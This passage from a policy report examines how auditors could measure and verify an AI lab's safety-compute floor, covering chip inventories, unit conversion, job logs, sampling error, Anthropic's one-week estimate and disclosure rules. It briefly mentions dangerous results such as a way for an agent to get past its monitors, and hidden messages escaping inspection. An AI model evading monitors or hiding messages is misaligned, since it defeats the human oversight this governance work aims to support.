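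The lab should get credit for the chip time the nonprofit uses, not the amount offered. Otherwise, the lab could offer a generous amount at the end of the quarter, when it had spare chips and the nonprofit had no experiments ready. Seventy units cost the example lab $70 million a quarter, and a nonprofit with a dozen researchers might struggle to use a tenth of that. The nonprofit would also need enough notice, technical help and storage to run its work.

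Compute for outside evaluators can follow the same rule. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should give independent evaluators adequate compute, staff and engineering support. Kodama and Chen report that the code also recommends at least 20 business days of access before a model's release. If an evaluator uses 5 units to test the example lab's model for dangerous behavior, the lab should add them to both its base and its safety count, as it would if its own staff ran the tests. If the evaluator rents the chips and bills the lab, the lab should still count the 5 units once.

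If a lab lends five of its 30 safety researchers to a nonprofit for a quarter and keeps paying them, it should still report 30 safety staff out of 400. The nonprofit may list the same five in its annual report, but a regulator adding up safety staff across the industry should count them only at the lab.

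## Measuring the base and checking the company's figures

Once a rule has settled whose chips and staff count, an auditor has to measure them. Anthropic has described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). That is fair for total compute, since chips are expensive, use a lot of power and come with invoices. The share used for safety is much harder to verify because that requires knowing what each computing job was for.

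To audit compute, an auditor could list the company's chips, choose a unit of measurement, check the category of each job, reconcile the total with other records, test a sample of the labels and compare the result with earlier quarters. Much the same steps work for staff, starting from the payroll instead of the list of chips.

### Listing the chips

The auditor starts with every chip that the company or its affiliates owned or rented during the quarter. Purchase records, leases and cloud contracts should give each chip's model, location and the dates it was available. The dates matter because new chips often arrive partway through a quarter. If 10,000 chips start work 30 days before the end of a 90-day quarter, they can supply 7.2 million chip-hours, compared with 21.6 million if they had started on the first day.

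Outside estimates of a developer's compute, such as Epoch AI's, are too rough to settle a dispute over a few percent, but they could show that a company had left a whole data center out of its figures.

### Choosing the unit

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Suppose a lab uses 100 chip-hours and gives 20 of them to safety. Those 20 run on older chips that are a third as fast as the newer chips used for the other 80, cost half as much per hour, and draw 70% as much power. In the table, one hour on a newer chip counts as 1 in every unit.

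| Unit | Safety | Everything else | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Energy | 14 | 80 | 14.9% |
| Dollars | 10 | 80 | 11.1% |
| Operations | 6.7 | 80 | 7.7% |

If a floor is measured in plain chip-hours, the lab can meet it by giving safety researchers old chips that nobody else wants. Researchers using those chips would need about 43 of every 100 chip-hours to reach 20% of operations.

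Counting the operations that each job really performs would create a different problem. Small experiments often keep chips waiting, so a safety team that ran many of them would get little credit for chips that no one else could use in the meantime. Dean and Larsen instead convert chip-hours to a common standard, such as the Nvidia H100:

converted chip-hours = chip-hours × speed of the chip ÷ speed of the standard chip

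This measures the capacity a job takes up, however well the job uses it, which is probably the best unit for a floor.

The regulator still has to define speed. A chip's arithmetic speed usually limits training, while how fast it reads its memory often limits how fast a model writes text. If the older chips had a third of the arithmetic speed but 60% of the memory speed, safety's share would be 7.7% measured by arithmetic and 13% measured by memory. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish the conversion rates they use. For a floor, having the regulator set the rates would be safer, because a company could otherwise choose rates that overvalue its safety team's chips.

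A data center's electricity meter works independently of the company's job records, so energy is a good check on the compute total. But it's a poor unit for the floor, because a team using less efficient chips would get more credit for the same computation.

A share measured in dollars depends on transfer prices, the prices one department of a company charges another. The example lab could inflate its safety spending by booking safety jobs at list price, but even prices set in good faith can distort the share. Suppose the lab charges more for guaranteed chips than for chips it can take back at any moment. The safety team pays $1.5 million a unit for guaranteed chips, while other research pays an average of $0.8 million because much of it runs overnight. Safety's 40 units then cost $60 million and the other 510 cost $408 million, so safety accounts for 12.8% of spending but 7.3% of research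 compute.

Old chips can also distort a base measured in dollars. Once a company has written off their cost, jobs on them can look almost free, so it could take nearly all of its capability research out of the base by running it on those chips. Charging every converted chip-hour the same average price fixes this. But the dollar share then always equals the chip-hour share, so measuring in dollars is useful only when the base combines compute with salaries.

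### Idle and reserved chips

Suppose the example lab has another 75 units of idle capacity. If the base is all compute, counting them raises a 20% obligation from 200 units to 215. Making a lab do more safety work because some of its chips broke down seems pointless, so a floor should normally leave idle chips out.

Excluding idle time from the base gives the lab a reason to record research as idle time. Recording 50 units of research compute as idle would cut a 20% obligation by 10 units. Power records can expose this, because a working chip draws much more electricity than an idle one. The rule could exclude only the idle time that these records support.

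Reserved chips raise the opposite problem, because a company may want credit for capacity its safety team never used. Suppose the company reserves 110 of its 550 research units for safety, but the safety team uses only 60 and capability jobs run on the other 50. The rule should count the units the team used, which makes safety's share 10.9% instead of the 20% reserved.

The audit also needs a minimum standard for what counts as compute use. A researcher can leave a session open all weekend with eight chips attached and nothing running, and a company short of its safety floor could open hundreds of such sessions to reach it. The auditor could set one threshold of chip activity for every team, treat any job below it as idle, and remove that job from both the safety count and the base.

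Long contracts add capacity that may never do useful work. According to Gan, Anthropic warns in its registration statement that it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if they change. This capacity should count toward the base only when a job runs on it.

### Recording what each job was for

Dean and Larsen propose a database in which companies log every job with its chip type, time and chip-hours. For a research job, companies would also record the owner, the code, the datasets, and links to any agents or further jobs that it started. For inference, they would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was used in training. They would link each monitoring job to the work it monitored.

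The links matter because agents start so many jobs. If a safety agent launches a 20-unit training run, the auditor can follow the link to see whether a product team later used the model.

For a floor, the log needs one more field, a safety label with a short written reason, which the job's owner enters before the job starts. The company can correct a label later, but the log should keep the old label, the date of the change and the name of whoever made it. Otherwise, a company that was 30 units short could relabel other experiments as safety work in the last week of the quarter without leaving a record.

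Some records will be legitimately missing because certain customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company doesn't keep their conversations. Dean and Larsen's log has no transcripts for these customers, so an auditor can't read what they asked but can still check who owns the account, who pays for it and whether the owner also sells data to the lab.

### Reconciling the total

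The chips on the list can supply only so many hours, and the records have to account for all of them:

capacity = logged jobs + idle time + unexplained time

Suppose contracts and delivery records show that the example lab had 1,090 units of capacity. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, recorded 1,000 units of work, and power records indicate 75 units of idle time. That leaves 15 units unexplained. The cause could be a faulty logging system or a cluster nobody connected to it. The auditor can look for the missing units in cloud invoices and electricity bills, which come from other companies.

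If the lab can't explain the gap, the rule can add the 15 units to research compute and give no safety credit for them. The base then rises from 550 to 565 units, and a 20% obligation rises from 110 to 113. The lab loses a little by keeping poor records, and it can't gain by running secret jobs on listed machines.

### Testing a sample of the labels

No auditor can read every job record, so the auditor next chooses chip-hours at random and examines the jobs they belonged to. Choosing chip-hours instead of jobs makes a large training run more likely to come up than a five-minute test. The auditor needs one sample from the safety count to find work that shouldn't be there, and another from outside the base to find hidden research.

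If a fraction *p* of the compute has the wrong label, the chance that a sample of *n* chip-hours misses all of it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 20 of the lab's 450 customer units are really research. A sample of 30 has a 26% chance of missing them all, and a sample of 66 has a 5% chance.

The safety sample has to measure errors as well as find them. Suppose the lab reports 125 safety units when it needs 110, and 3 of the 30 chip-hours in the sample are mislabeled. The best estimate is that 10% of the count is wrong, which leaves 112.5 units, enough to pass. But with such a small sample, the 95% confidence range for the error is about 2 to 27%, so the true count could be anywhere from 92 to 122. If the auditor checked 300 chip-hours and found 30 errors, the range would narrow to about 108 to 116. A drafter should decide in advance whether the lab passes if the best estimate meets the floor, or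 only if the low end of the range does. Using the low end would give the lab a reason to pay for a larger sample.

Dean and Larsen also propose that a company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside its capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each used. Outside researchers could then debate whether the projects were labeled correctly.

Still, Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that further measures could keep an audit's error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error for the example lab is 60 units, which could hide most of its 70-unit shortfall under a 20% floor on research compute. It is also more than a 5% floor on all compute would require, which is 50 units. Safety compute is small compared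 with the lab's research and total compute, so an audit that works well for a cap on capability research may be too imprecise for a safety floor.

### Comparing with earlier quarters

A sudden change in the safety count is worth breaking down by project. Suppose the example lab's count rises from 40 units to 110. Its records show that 25 of the extra 70 units came from new projects and 45 from projects that the lab had counted as capability research the quarter before.

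The auditor should start with those 45. If the projects now have a different purpose, the code, staff or tests have probably changed too. If only the definition has changed, the lab should recalculate the earlier quarter using the new definition. The earlier count then becomes 85 units, and the real increase is 25.

The figures also have to cover the whole quarter. If a company's safety share was 15% in one week and 5% in the other twelve, its average was 5.8%, but it might publish only the 15% if it could choose the week.

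### Anthropic's one-week estimate

The closest thing to a real measurement of a safety share covers a single week in July. Anthropic put safety at about 6% of its research compute for that week and about 12% of the AI-driven part. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that the company called both figures conservative, because it had counted work as capability if it served safety and capability equally.

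Whether the figures are conservative depends on which definition of safety compute they are compared with. Work that mainly served safety but also made models a little more capable presumably counted as safety in full. Dean and Larsen's definition would count that work as capability compute because it had some benefit to capability, so the safety share would be lower than 6%.

The two percentages also limit how much research compute the AI-driven work can have used. Let *a* be its share of research compute, and *s* the safety share of all the other research:

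0.06 = 0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*)

Since *s* can't be negative, *a* can't be much more than one half. If *a* was a quarter, safety made up 4% of the other research. An auditor can run this kind of check whenever a company publishes one percentage for a total and another for part of it.

Anthropic's caveats about standard methods and human expertise, which Business Today reported, apply to these figures too. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if labs coordinate to slow down. The estimate would be weak evidence of compliance. A lab at 6% passes a 5% floor, but it would fail if slightly more than a sixth of its safety compute were mislabeled, and a sample of 30 chip-hours could easily be too small to show whether that had happened.

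Investors have less information, because the registration statement describes Anthropic's compute as one fungible pool, and the limits Gan calculated from the accounts don't separate safety from other research. A financial auditor can confirm what the whole pool cost without learning what any particular job was for, so audited accounts can help reconcile the total but can't confirm the 6%.

### What outsiders can check

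The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things people can verify now or in the near future. Compute is easy to quantify, and few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. Outsiders have several ways to check what kind of computing a chip is doing, but almost none to check whether the work is for safety.

Cloud providers are well placed to check a company's figures because they run the machines. Gan cites *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, for the point that providers can see whether a job is training or inference. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while customer inference rises and falls with the time of day. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time running inference to generate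 attempts. Even when a provider recognizes a training run, it can't tell whether the run is meant to make a model more honest or better at selling things.

Chip monitoring has a similar limit. Gan also cites a 2023 proposal by Shavit for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, and the developer would later have to show inspectors which training run had produced it. This could reveal a large run that a lab had left out of its base. It would help less with the many small experiments that make up much of a lab's research, and it would not show what those experiments were for.

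Newer work tries to verify the computing jobs a company declares. An inspector can rerun a random sample on trusted machines and compare the outputs. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, this is probably practical, although it's unclear whether inspectors could keep hidden messages below 1% of the data leaving the machines.

According to the same post, limiting the connections between server racks is practical. Replacing links that carry about 400 gigabytes a second with ones that carry 100 megabytes a second would make the connections about 4,000 times slower. The chips could still be used to serve customers, but training a large model across racks would be difficult. Wiping the chips' memory to remove hidden copies of a model may be impractical, because inspectors would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory in a rack.

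These methods could give a regulator good evidence that the example lab's 450 customer units weren't training a model. But the lab could still use those units to generate training data, because that is also inference. Rerunning a safety experiment shows that the lab ran the code it declared, but people would still have to decide whether the experiment was safety research.

Outsiders can also look at what labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* analyzes 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, using an AI model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. This is an easy way to follow a lab's public research over time, but it measures publications, which can take vastly different amounts of compute to produce. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret,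 so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of their research overall.

### Publishing the work or judging it

An auditor with perfect records would still have to decide how to count an experiment that helps both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project gives two answers.

The paper favors the publication rule, under which a company can count any work it publishes. Approved exceptions to publication would include code that reveals a model's architecture, and safety researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was still made public.

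This mostly avoids arguments over labels, but it could make the safety work less useful. The AI Futures Project warns that a company may not let researchers use its latest production code and algorithms if they have to publish their code. The researchers might then study models that differ in important ways from the ones the company is about to release. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way for an agent to get past its monitors.

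Publication also doesn't show how much compute the work took. A lab could publish a modest paper and claim that 50 units went into it, so the auditor still needs the job log to connect each result with its chip-hours. Because papers take months to write, a rule could give credit in the quarter when the work runs and withdraw it if nothing has been published after, say, six months.

The group's alternative, which it considers competitive, keeps the work private. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the floor based on that gain. Whether to raise or lower it is debatable, since Gan's spillover result supports raising it and the group's own caution supports lowering it.

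The audit would mainly require expert time. If the example lab runs 500 safety experiments a quarter and an auditor needs a day to judge each, the work would occupy about eight full-time auditors. All of them would need to understand frontier research well enough to value an idea that the company hasn't tried yet. Auditing a sample would take fewer people, but the lab's own researchers would still know the most about an idea's value, and their employer would benefit from a low estimate. The auditors would also learn many of the company's secrets, and perhaps those of its competitors.

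A drafter could make publication the default and allow private review for work too sensitive to release. Privately reviewed work would need a limit, perhaps a quarter of the safety count, because companies would otherwise soon claim that most of their work was sensitive.

### People inside the company

Dean and Larsen expect some risk of misreporting to remain after an audit. Executives might lie, or staff might deceive the executives. A company might also drift toward favorable labels without anyone intending to deceive.

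Whistleblower protection is most useful against lies. To relabel 70 units of experiments, the example lab would probably need many researchers to cooperate, and any of them could report it. Protection helps less with drift, because people who believe a label have nothing to report. Auditors could check for drift by asking randomly chosen researchers what their latest jobs were for and comparing the answers with the log.

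Auditors who work inside the company can ask such questions all year. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor key metrics, such as the company's measurements of compute allocation.

ETV Bharat quotes an Anthropic co-founder as calling METR's autumn assessment separate from that plan. Under the assessment's terms, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A floor needs stricter terms. The company could hide project names and methods, but it should have no right to redact the size of the base,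 the safety count or the auditor's estimate of the error.

### What the company has to disclose

Proposals differ on who should see the figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have companies send confidential quarterly reports to a regulator, while Fist and colleagues suggest companies voluntarily publish a breakdown of their compute. Dean and Larsen favor public disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, including the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. A floor could use both kinds of report, with the job records going to the regulator and the totals and error estimate going to the public.

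Disclosure can also trigger other duties. IFP proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for them. If a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to move compute and staff into serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. The records for a safety floor would help show whether the company had moved them.

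Companies also need a reason to report honestly. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the compute figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving them as soon as possible to documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be very sure that the figures they put their names to were true.
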